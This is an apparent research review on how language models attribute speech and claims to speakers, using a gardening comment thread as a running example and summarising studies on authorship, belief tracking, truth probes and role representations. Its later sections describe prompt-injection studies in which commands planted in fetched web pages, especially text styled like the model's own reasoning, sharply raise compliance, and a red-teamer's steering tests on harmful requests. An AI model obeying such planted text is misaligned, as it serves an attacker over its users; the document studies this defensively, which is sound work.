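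The kind of text also matters. Sung and colleagues built more test documents from other sources, again with two to four authors each. DeBERTa scored 0.913 on posts from science and technology forums but only 0.609 on instructions, while Mistral scored 0.694 on instructions. Instructions follow strict conventions, which leave less room for personal style. The authors of the gardening page should therefore be harder to tell apart, since nearly every sentence tells the reader how to water tomatoes.

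### Grouping comments by author

Author diarization goes beyond finding changes by assigning every comment in a discussion to an author, so comments by a person who returns are grouped together. It doesn't require names, so six comments might be labeled 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, with one number per author.

Boenninghoff and colleagues built such a system for discussions of up to ten comments on Zeit Online. The style model described earlier first turns each comment into a list of numbers. A second network processes these lists in order and marks the comments one author at a time. Because it can mark a comment twice or miss one, a final step chooses the most likely sequence that gives each comment exactly one author.

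The system assigned 15.6% of comments to the wrong person in discussions with up to four authors, and 17.5% in discussions with up to six. Replacing the style model with a general German language model raised the error to about 20% in both cases, so training on style helped, though the general model's activations were already quite useful.

The error rate rose from 12.6% with two authors to 21.7% with five, then fell to 16.3% with six. One likely reason for the drop is that a discussion has at most ten comments, so with six authors most people write only once or twice. If six people write one comment each, a program could get everything right by labelling every comment as a new author's. When there was only one author, the system still attributed about 13% of the comments to somebody else.

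This task is easier than a language model's task with extracted text. The system is given the start and end of every comment and can use the whole discussion, including later comments, to assign an earlier one, while a model predicting the next token has only the text so far. The researchers also discarded discussions containing comments of fewer than ten tokens, which would exclude the gardening thread because Reyes's reply is too short. An error rate of 16% under these conditions suggests that anonymous comments often contain enough evidence to group them by author, but that many groupings will be wrong.

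### When everyone is discussing the same thing

People who seem to have recognisable styles may just be writing about different things. Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith (2023) tested this in *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* They used transcripts of ten-minute phone calls between people who mostly didn't know each other and had been given a topic to discuss. A model had to decide whether two transcripts, each containing one side of a call, came from the same person.

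The researchers first paired transcripts without regard to topic, then made the task harder in two steps. In the first step, transcripts from different people shared an assigned topic, while transcripts from the same person had different topics. In the second, which is the closest to a comment thread, each pair of different people came from the same call, so they had talked about the same things in the same order.

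| Model | No control of topic | Same assigned topic | Same call |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR, trained on Reddit authors | 0.837 | 0.722 | 0.543 |
| SBERT, trained on meaning | 0.621 | 0.514 | 0.174 |

Each score is the chance that the model rates a random pair of texts from one speaker as more similar than a random pair from two speakers, so guessing gives 0.5. LUAR, which was trained on text from a million Reddit users, did well except when the two people were on the same call, where it did little better than guessing. SBERT did far worse than guessing. It compares what texts are about, so it tends to rate two people on one call as more similar than one person on two calls.

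Another model, trained to disregard topic, had a smaller drop in score, from 0.680 to 0.646, on a slightly different version of the transcripts. So these models can still detect some personal style when topic is no help, though only a modest amount.

Training on the phone calls raised the scores a great deal, but part of the improvement probably came from another shortcut. SBERT reached 0.935 on pairs from the same call. Aggazzotti and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat shared nouns as a sign of two different speakers, since partners on a call shared about 20% of their nouns and one person's calls on different topics shared about 11%. This rule works only when the test pairs different speakers who share more nouns than one speaker's calls do. The same trained model scored 0.530 on pairs without topic control.

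People in the same conversation may also be hard to tell apart because they really do speak alike. Aggazzotti and colleagues point out that people adapt their way of speaking to the person they are talking to. If commenters do this too, moss_42 and Reyes might become harder to distinguish the longer they argue.

The models also improved as the researchers gave them more of each transcript, levelling off after about 75 utterances, which is far more than most commenters write. The researchers had to delete the first five utterances because people introduced themselves there, and their names made the task much easier. Usernames on a web page help a model in the same way. Without them, it has to rely on style, opinions and the flow of the argument.

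None of these models was trained mainly to predict the next token, and a large language model may pick up on much subtler cues. But training rewards a language model for using any cue that predicts the next word, whether it concerns the speaker or the topic. On many pages, tracking the topic will bring most of the benefit of tracking speakers. The speakers in the gardening thread are harder to tell apart because everyone is discussing blight. Reyes and moss_42 differ mainly in what they believe about spraying, which measures of style may miss entirely.

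### What models lose when a boundary has no heading

Freeburg used chapter headings in books to measure how a base model's predictions change when a text loses the short line that announces a new part. The experiment compares three versions of the same text. The first keeps the heading with its Markdown symbol, as in "## CHAPTER IV." The second removes the symbol but keeps the line "CHAPTER IV." The third removes the whole line.

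Each model predicted the same passages of ordinary prose in every version, and only the surrounding text changed, so any difference in the penalty came from the headings. For the deletions, Freeburg used only the twelve works whose headings were bare labels, because deleting a descriptive title would also have removed information about the chapter.

Deleting the heading made the following prose harder to predict for all five base models, which ranged from 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters. The effect was small, between 1% and 3% of what the models gained from having 7,936 tokens of earlier text instead of 768. Removing only the heading's Markdown symbol had no detectable effect on any of the five. A sixth model, tested later, showed the same loss from deletion but predicted text with bare headings very slightly better than text with Markdown.

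Freeburg then used one of the models to track the loss through all of *Moby-Dick*. The extra penalty was largest over the first sixteen tokens after a deleted heading, about a quarter as large over the next 48, and undetectable after roughly a thousand. The worked example leads us to expect this pattern, because a missing label raises the loss most at the start, before the model has read enough text to infer the speaker. But the chapters of *Moby-Dick* have titles such as "Loomings", so part of this loss may come from the missing title words rather than the missing boundary.

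Freeburg also had two of the smaller models continue the text from places where a heading had been deleted. With normal random sampling, they wrote no new heading in 62 attempts. The checking software flagged one continuation, but this was a false positive caused by numbered endnotes. If the same holds for threads, a base model given comments without usernames would probably continue without adding usernames, whether or not it had detected a change of speaker.

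All of this concerns chapters and headings, so applying it to speakers is an inference. Like a heading, a username above a comment is a short line that marks a boundary, and deleting it probably makes the comment harder to predict. The effect could be larger than that of deleting a chapter heading, because a username also connects the comment to everything else that person has written on the page. Or it could be smaller, because a comment that opens with "No need" already signals a change of speaker.

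The finding about symbols doesn't apply to quotations. A heading line still marks the boundary without its "##", but nothing shows that moss_42's line is a quotation once the ">" is gone. Removing the ">" is therefore closer to deleting the whole heading.

A direct test would compare three versions of real threads: one with the usernames, one with every username replaced by the same word, and one with the username lines removed. The difference between the last two would show how much it helps a model to know that a new comment has begun, and the difference between the first two would show how much it helps to know who wrote it.

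## How a model connects a claim to the person who made it

To attribute a claim, a model must do more than detect speaker changes. We can test attribution with a question such as "According to moss_42, what does spraying at noon do?" The correct answer is that it stops blight, because that is what moss_42 said. A model that answers "spreads blight" has failed at attribution, even if spraying at noon does spread blight.

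The line that moss_42 pasted is harder to attribute, because the advice is Reyes's and only the rejection is moss_42's. Suppose Reyes had added another layer by writing in her reply, "moss_42 thinks I said that watering at the base cures blight." Reyes wrote that sentence, but it reports moss_42's opinion about what she said, and we have only her word that moss_42 holds it. Nobody in the thread claims that watering at the base cures blight, because Reyes never said it and moss_42 only attributes it to her. A model that matches each claim with the nearest name will get this wrong.

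### Looking back at the right word

Researchers first studied this kind of problem with simple facts about people and objects, and called it entity binding. If a text mentions a red cup and a blue bottle, the model's activations have to link "red" to "cup". *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of this research. Work from 2021 showed that activations represent the changing states of things in a text. In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt described "binding IDs", internal labels that connect an attribute to the thing it belongs to. In 2024, Dai and colleagues found labels that record order, such as whether a thing was the first or second of its kind.

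Prakash and colleagues used these ordering labels to explain how a model answers questions about what a character believes. They analysed Llama-3-70B-Instruct in most detail and also tested Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other did. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains.

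The model first labels each character, container and drink by order, so Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink. It then stores copies of Carla's label and the cup's label in the activations at the word "coffee", as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model puts copies of the same two labels at the end of the prompt, as a pointer. The pointer leads back to the matching address, a step that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback.

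Attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, does the matching. The weight that the last token $t$ gives to an earlier token $s$ is

$$\text{weight}(t \to s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The model computes a list of numbers, $q_t$, from the activations at the last token, which include the pointer. It computes another list, $k_s$, from the activations at the earlier token, which include the address. Each list has length $d$. When the pointer and address match, the product is large and most of the weight goes to the earlier token.

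The first lookback retrieves only the label "second drink". The model then uses this label as a new pointer and retrieves the word "coffee" in a second lookback. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the steps take place in these layers:

| Layers | Position in the text | What the activations contain |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers | Order labels for characters and containers |
| 33–38 | Drinks | Address, plus the drink's own order label |
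| 34–52 | End of the prompt | Order label of the answer |
| From 56 | End of the prompt | The answer itself |

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on two stories and copied activations from the second run into the first. In the second story, Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were different, so the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the last token's activations from a layer after 56, the model's answer to the original story changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. This is unsurprising because those activations already contained the answer.

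Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both questions. So at those layers, the copied activations must have represented something like "the first drink" and not yet "tea". This result is hard to explain if the model simply carries the word forward from the story to the question.

In another experiment, the second story used the same words but reversed the order of its two sentences. The researchers replaced the activations at "coffee" and "beer" with those of the same words from the reordered story. In layers 33 to 38, this switched the answer from "coffee" to "beer", although both words stayed in place. The address and the drink's order label had moved with the activations.

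The 80 cases were all ones the model answered correctly, so these experiments show how a model succeeds but don't measure how often it does. Prakash and colleagues chose the three models because each answered more than 80% of such questions correctly. Most of the other models they tried, especially the smaller ones, were less consistent.

When the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, a third lookback brings information about Carla into the answer about Bob. The researchers found that this happens in layers 24 to 31, but they could not establish exactly what the model retrieves because the story had only two characters.

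### Beliefs that the text states

Bob and Carla never say what they believe, so the model has to infer it from what they did, whereas commenters usually state their opinions. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compares inferred beliefs with stated ones, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The paper uses models of 7 and 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

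The models did not need a lookback to what a character saw when that character's belief was stated. When the researchers changed whom an observer could see, inferred beliefs changed in about 99% of cases, but stated beliefs stayed the same in all of the Qwen cases and 95% of the Mistral cases. Both kinds of belief still ended up in much the same small part of the activations, which Steele and colleagues call a value slot.

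The slot contains the colour but doesn't determine whose colour it is. The researchers found the part of the activations that controlled answers about Anna's belief, but replacing it changed answers about reality almost as strongly. A separate part at the end of the question, the router, determines whether the model answers with Anna's colour or the real one. When the researchers copied the router from an example about a different object in a different colour, the answer switched between Anna's colour and the real one in every test case, and the other example's colour never appeared. When they removed the router for belief from OLMo-2's activations, accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero.

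In one Qwen model, a probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. That information is therefore present at the word, but the part of the activations that controls the answer does not depend on it, so a simple probe would have been misleading.

Steele and colleagues also tested nested beliefs. Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must complete a sentence about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Base models, which have had no post-training, failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, mostly by giving the true colour. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% before post-training and 94% after it. But the base version also reached nearly 100% when the prompt led it through the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, so post-training may mainly bring out an ability the model already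 had. In Qwen's post-trained 7B version, the nested belief used the same value slot as a simple one, and in a 14B base model the nested belief had its own router. Each of these last two findings comes from a single model.

### From two-sentence stories to a comment thread

Attribution is easier in the drinks stories than in a thread. Each character has a separate container, so the word "cup" is enough to find the coffee, and Carla's name only determines whether the answer should be "unknown". In the gardening thread, Reyes and moss_42 both make claims about spraying, so a model can't tell their claims apart by topic and has to use the speaker.

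The text presents one of the two colours of Steele's cup as a belief and the other as reality, but people on web pages mostly just assert things. Only the username above "Spraying leaves at noon stops blight" marks it as moss_42's opinion, and that username may have been removed.

Without a name to label, the model might still use something like "the second commenter", based on style and position, though neither study tests this. It is also unclear which order label Reyes would have after she returns to answer moss_42. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in BigToM, a collection of more complicated stories, so the results are less likely to depend on one template. However, those stories are still short and name their characters.

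### Who is speaking in novels and on television

Novels test attribution over longer stretches of text. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026) distinguishes quotations by how the narrator introduces them. Explicit quotations are introduced with a name, such as "Sarrasine cried", and anaphoric ones with a pronoun or a description, such as "she said". Implicit quotations, which are common in rapid dialogue, have no introduction. A web comment with a username above it resembles an explicit quotation, but it resembles an implicit one if the username is stripped from the page.

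That difference used to have a large effect on accuracy. In *Improving Automatic Quotation Attribution in Literary Novels* (2023), Vishnubhotla, Rudzicz and colleagues tested several systems on 22 English novels. On novels it had not been trained on, the best system identified the speaker of 97% of explicit quotations but only 53% of the rest.

General-purpose language models then improved quickly on the harder kinds of quotation. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024) tested Llama 3 by giving it a passage and a list of the characters with their aliases. The 8-billion-parameter version beat ChatGPT by up to 19 percentage points and the 2023 system by 12. Most of the gain came from quotations without an explicit speaker, where a model has to follow the conversation.

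Some of the remaining errors come from identifying the possible speakers and have little to do with following an argument. Many systems first group all the words that refer to one character, such as "Elizabeth", "Miss Bennet" and "she", and then choose among the groups. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* found that for 2% of quotations, the true speaker was not among the candidates even when the system had a very large context. A similar problem occurs on web pages when people call moss_42 "moss" or "the guy above".

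None of this tests moss_42's pasted line. Vishnubhotla and colleagues left out quotations within quotations and considered only dialogue in quotation marks.

Novels also give models an advantage, since famous books are common in training data and a model may remember who said what. *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar advantage in television. The researchers annotated 200 clips from four series, including *Friends* and *House M.D.*, and asked models to identify each line's speaker, the people it addresses and the earlier line it answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received video, sound and a transcript, did best overall. The researchers then replaced each character's name with a random letter, so Sheldon Cooper might become "Character C".

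| Task for Gemini 2.0 Flash | Real names | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, accuracy | 78.6% | 13.7% |
| People addressed, F1 | 68.1 | 15.7 |
| Which line it answers, F1 | 89.5 | 88.4 |
| Whole threads exactly right, F1 | 34.6 | 33.5 |

When characters were labeled with letters, Gemini identified speakers less accurately than a simple rule based on whose face was on screen most, which scored 34.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on what it remembered about the shows, but they did not measure how much of the drop in accuracy this explains. I would be cautious about expecting the same drop on web pages, because a username like moss_42 is printed above the comment. It is as arbitrary as "Character C", but Gemini had to work out which letter belonged to which person on screen.

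Replacing the names barely affected the model's ability to link replies, but the task was easy, so this is limited evidence about anonymous threads. A rule that always linked a line to the one before it scored 92.7, higher than any of the models. People on forums often answer a comment much further up, so the rule should do worse there, and a model's score might fall too. Small linking errors also accumulate over a thread, which helps explain why the model got so few threads exactly right.

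Reply links matter for attribution because the meaning of a short comment depends on the comment it answers. For example, we can tell what "No need" means only if we know that it answers "Water at the base".

### When the claim is false

A model can also fail at attribution because it checks whether the claim is true instead of who made it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found an apparently general weakness in how models handle beliefs. In one task, models answered questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but models often said no when X was false. They scored 54.4% on first-person beliefs and 80.7% on third-person beliefs.

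The third-person result applies to comment threads, since moss_42 is a third person to an assistant reading the page for somebody else. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the published version of the study, reports that newer models had almost no trouble with third-person beliefs, with accuracy only 1.6% lower when the belief was false. The first-person problem would apply if moss_42 asked the assistant to summarise moss_42's own opinion.

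Even the first-person weakness depends heavily on wording. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested 9 models with 18 expressions of belief, such as "I suppose" and "I was told". Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 51% to 88%, while encouraging them to fact-check lowered it. The models could evidently report the belief but often judged whether the claim was true instead.

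*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), a later version of the study, extends it to 10 models. The models were more accurate on true claims than on false ones by 50 percentage points with "I vaguely remember" and by 28 with "I believe". With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false claims. The table gives accuracy on false claims under different instructions, averaged over the 10 models.

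| Expression | No instruction | Must fact-check | May fact-check | Must not fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

The results differed widely between models. Without an instruction, Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of the false beliefs, while the larger Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed 33%. When told not to fact-check, the Qwen model confirmed 96%.

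The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. When the reasoning included a fact check, the final answer was right for 25.1% of false beliefs, compared with 75.8% when it didn't. Nguyen and Salim also reduced attention from the answer to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The same change had little or no effect on most of the other models and made one worse.

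One weakness of the benchmark is that the correct answer is always "yes". Moving "yes" to a different position did not change the overall pattern, so the models weren't just picking the first option. But an instruction that made models more inclined to agree would also raise their scores. To rule this out, researchers would need questions whose answer is "no", such as "I believe that X. Do I doubt that X?" Nguyen and Salim leave similar questions to future work.

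The verb can also affect third-person reports. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 open models, compared passages containing "John thinks" with passages that only describe where John looks. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "thinks". So if an assistant writes "moss_42 thinks that spraying stops blight", the verb may suggest that moss_42 is wrong.

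### Truth probes that find somebody's opinion

Researchers would like to read from a model's activations whether it represents a claim as true, because its answers may not show this. One method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe without telling it which claims are true. The model reads each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and the probe gives each version a probability, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises

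$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term discourages the probe from giving both versions a probability of one half. The hope was that few things in a model's activations besides knowledge would fit this pattern.

But opinions fit it too. Suppose a probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 whenever moss_42 would say yes, and the reverse whenever moss_42 would say no. Both terms are then zero, whether or not moss_42 is right about blight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the same holds for any property that divides questions into two groups.

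They then showed that this happens in practice. The language model Chinchilla read film reviews, and the probes were meant to detect whether each review was positive. The researchers added a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and introduced her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Contrast-consistent search and two other methods that use no labels then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's.

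In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice deliberately misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion on the text being classified. When that text was about a company, nearly half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The two other methods mostly still gave the correct topic.

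The experiments don't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film-review test, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the final answer. Probes trained with correct labels also worked well throughout, so information about the review itself was still in the activations. The methods that used no labels picked up whatever was most prominent.

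Labels aren't conclusive, because what a probe measures can shift during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model may represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. The change affected statements related to the conversation, while representations of general facts mostly stayed the same. It also occurred when the researchers replayed a conversation that another model had written. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the researchers trained a probe on a model's first answers and kept it fixed as the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's readings followed the answer the model ended up keeping. The paper also cites an experiment in which one model's assertion shifted another model's internal representation of whether a claim was true.

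Some evidence suggests that models represent truth and other people's opinions separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, and another to distinguish what people in a past era believed from what they considered false. The two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activations. According to the paper, however, the truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

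*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) offers a way to check which of the two a probe has found. The researchers first ask the ordinary assistant a question five times and keep it only if the assistant answers consistently and correctly. They then have the model play a character who denies that answer, and test whether the probe still gives the assistant's original view. The paper reports that lie detectors can fail under role-play. A similar check for comment threads would swap the claims made by Reyes and moss_42 without changing the wording. If a probe's reading for "Spraying leaves at noon stops blight" changed after the swap, the probe would be measuring something about the speaker as well as the claim.

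## How a model represents whose turn it is

In moss_42's comment, moss_42 is speaking and Reyes is the person being answered. In Reyes's reply, they switch places. A model could track this by representing each person separately, with a pattern in its activations that stands for Reyes wherever she comes up. It could also have one representation for the current speaker and another for the person they are talking to, and reuse both at every turn. A representation of role would differ from both of these, because if a search tool fetched the page, the role stays the same throughout, even when the speaker changes.

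| Text being processed | Present speaker | Other speaker | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| moss_42's comment | moss_42 | Dana Reyes | Tool output |
| Reyes's reply | Dana Reyes | moss_42 | Tool output |

Researchers can compare turns to tell whether a representation stands for Reyes or for whoever is speaking. When Reyes stops speaking and moss_42 starts, a representation of Reyes should stay the same, while a representation of the current speaker should switch from her to moss_42.

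### The present speaker and the other speaker

Emotions are useful for this comparison because two people in one conversation can feel different things. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had a language model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a random emotion, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant.

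For each of 171 emotions, the researchers then looked for directions in Claude's activations, meaning patterns that become stronger when the emotion is present. They did this four times, once for each combination of whose turn it was and whose emotion they were looking for:

| | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| During the human's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| During the assistant's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

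If Claude had one representation for the human's sadness and another for the assistant's, the two directions in each column would match. To compare two directions $a$ and $b$, the researchers used cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The two directions for the present speaker were highly similar, and so were the two for the other speaker. But the similarity between a present-speaker direction and an other-speaker direction from the same turns was close to zero. Claude seems to represent the same range of emotions twice, once for whoever is speaking and once for the person they are talking to.

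The researchers also replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and got very similar directions, both in bare transcripts and in transcripts presented as a story the assistant was telling. The pair of representations is therefore not tied to the human or the assistant, and Claude would probably use it for Reyes and moss_42 too.

However, the study used dialogues with only two speakers. It doesn't test cases like the gardening thread after the spammer joins, when "the other speaker" could be Reyes or moss_42. The other-speaker directions also seem to represent partly how the present speaker might react, not only what the other person feels.

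Claude can switch to the next speaker before that speaker's first word. In the study's format, "Assistant:" comes before each reply. The researchers wrote eight messages whose mood should differ from that of the reply, including one from a user who had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Emotion readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with those at the colon (0.11). The readings at the colon predicted the emotions in the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the earlier readings. The label identified the next speaker in this study, but on a page without names, a model has to infer who is speaking from cues such as "No need".

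Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of each character's emotion that would be present even when the character was hiding the emotion or talking about something else. They trained a classifier on synthetic dialogues of this kind. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But it hardly responded to ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to most strongly contained little emotion. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the synthetic dialogues.

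A model may not need to keep a lasting record of a person's emotion if it can look the emotion up again. When a text about two people with different emotions mentioned one of them again, such as with "her" for a calm friend, that person's emotion reappeared in the model's later layers. This resembles the lookbacks that other researchers found in stories about Bob and Carla. Claude could have general-purpose representations for the present speaker and the other speaker, and retrieve facts about a particular person when the text mentions them.

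Models also have a direction for at least one particular character, the assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) collected activation directions for many types of character and found that they differed mainly in how far the model was operating as its default assistant. Anthropic reports that base models have a very similar axis, associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. The axis describes what sort of character is speaking, so a therapist quoted on a web page might score high on it even though the page is tool output.

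*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent a trait such as assertiveness differently depending on the character the prompt tells them to play. So a probe developed on an assistant's normal replies may work less well when the model is writing as moss_42. This doesn't necessarily contradict the emotion study, which changed the labels on speakers in a dialogue, not the character the model itself adopted.

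### Probes trained on role tags

Role tags mark the role of each text, so an assistant doesn't have to infer it from the wording. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these tags affect what a model represents. They distinguished five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Reasoning is the text that a model writes for itself before it answers.

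A probe trained on ordinary conversations could identify the role from style alone, because users tend to ask questions and assistants tend to answer them. To prevent this, the researchers took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five versions of each passage, one wrapped in the tags for each role. The words were the same in all five versions, so a probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They left out the activations at the tags themselves. They also added random filler where necessary so that the probe couldn't identify the role from a passage's position in the sequence.

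The probe is linear, and it converts its score for each role $r$, $w_r \cdot h + b_r$, into a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\,w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}}$$

The researchers used a probe only if it was accurate on held-out web passages and could also identify roles in real conversations, which were not part of its training.

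They first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They ran the conversation with the correct tags, then with no tags, and finally with all of it inside user tags. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to the role in which each piece of text was originally written.

| Text originally written as | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
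|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probe still classified the model's earlier reasoning as reasoning when it was inside user tags, and gave the user role a probability of only 2%. If the tags determined the readings, putting everything in user tags should have made the probe classify all the text as the user's, and removing the tags should have made it much less certain.

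The researchers repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations that included messages from real users. This time they put everything inside tool tags, the tags an assistant's software would normally place around a fetched web page. These are the results for the users' messages:

| Model | Reads as user, in user tags | Reads as user, in tool tags | Reads as tool, in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
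| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Between 76% and 88% of the probability stayed with the user role when user text was placed in tool tags. The tags affected assistant text even less, with 85% to 98% of the probability staying with the assistant role. Style had more influence than tags from the early layers onwards.

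The tags had some effect, which percentages near 100% can understate. In gpt-oss-20b, the odds that a token belonged to the user fell from about 330:1 to about 7:1. In gpt-oss-120b, they fell only from 7.5:1 to 5.8:1. These odds are rough because they come from probabilities averaged over many tokens.

A text's position in the sequence also matters, at least for the system role. Ye and colleagues found that the system reading declined steadily with distance from the start, and that inserting system tags further down did not raise it. A system prompt normally comes first, so position is a reliable clue to the system role in ordinary use, as style is for the user and assistant roles.

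### From probe readings to compliance

The researchers then tested whether the readings predict what a model does. In 1,000 trials, gpt-oss-20b worked as an agent with access to tools and had to summarise a web page containing an injected command. Only the text around the command changed between trials. The researchers grouped the trials by how strongly the readings indicated that the command came from the user. The model complied in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

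They found the same relationship for injected text that resembled the model's own reasoning. Over 626 trials, compliance rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning reading to 90% in the group with the highest. The injected text had an average reading of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rewording the same arguments in ordinary prose lowered the reading to 29%. Across the six models in that test, it also reduced average compliance from 61% to 10%. These models date from 2025, so the rates may be quite different for current ones.

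Ye and colleagues conclude that models misidentify who is speaking. In their account, a text's style and its tags produce the same internal signal, style produces it more strongly, and the model gives the text the authority of the role the text seems to have.

### Does the probe detect the speaker or the expected style?

The probe might instead detect what style of writing the model predicts will come next. In training, the text after a user tag was mostly questions and requests, so the tag makes the model predict these with higher probability. If a recipe follows the tag, the tag's main trace in the activations might be a slightly stronger prediction of questions and requests. A probe trained on recipes and other web text would learn to detect that prediction. It would then respond strongly to a real user's message, with or without tags, because a message full of requests leads the model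 to predict more of them.

On this reading, using identical text keeps style out of the probe's training data, but it can't undo the association between tags and styles that the model learned in its own training. The results with missing and misleading tags fit both interpretations, which differ in what else the activations contain. The model might represent the expected style in one direction and the true tag in another, so the activations would still contain the information needed for a correct answer. The tags also remain in the prompt, where the model can attend to them. Researchers could test this by training a probe on text in which every style appears equally often inside every tag. If the probe identified the tags accurately, the boundary between roles would exist in the activations, and the problem would be that the model uses it too little.

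A property that a probe identifies more accurately doesn't necessarily have more influence on a model's activations. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a speech model, in which one probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and another identified the speech sound with 70.3%.

Their remedy is to reverse the probe and predict the activations from a list of known properties. The contribution of a property $f$ is the increase in prediction error when the researchers leave it out:

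$$\text{contribution}(f) = E(\text{all properties except } f) - E(\text{all properties})$$

For roles, the list could include the tag, the style, the words and the place in the text. If leaving out only the tag raised the error, the activations would contain information about the tag that the others don't supply. But the method is still observational, as Shen and colleagues note, so it can't show whether the model uses that information.

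Mogford, who tests AI systems professionally by attacking them, repeated the main role-probe experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single graphics card. He found the same trends, though not effects of exactly the same size. He then tested whether the probe's reasoning direction affects how the model treats text or only correlates with it, by changing the activations along that direction and leaving the text as it was.

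At first the answer seemed to be yes, but he withdrew that conclusion because his method may have been too weak to reveal any cause. When he raised the reading of plainly worded text to 0.93, the model complied with 25% of 16 harmful requests, compared with 75% for reasoning-style text with the same reading. But compliance also barely changed when he tried a direction that should have affected it directly, the difference between cases where the model had complied and cases where it had refused.

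In a stronger intervention, Mogford replaced the activations of the reasoning-style text with those of the plain version, and compliance dropped from 75% to 25%. A random change of the same size reduced compliance just as much, so the experiment can't show that the change in role information caused the drop.

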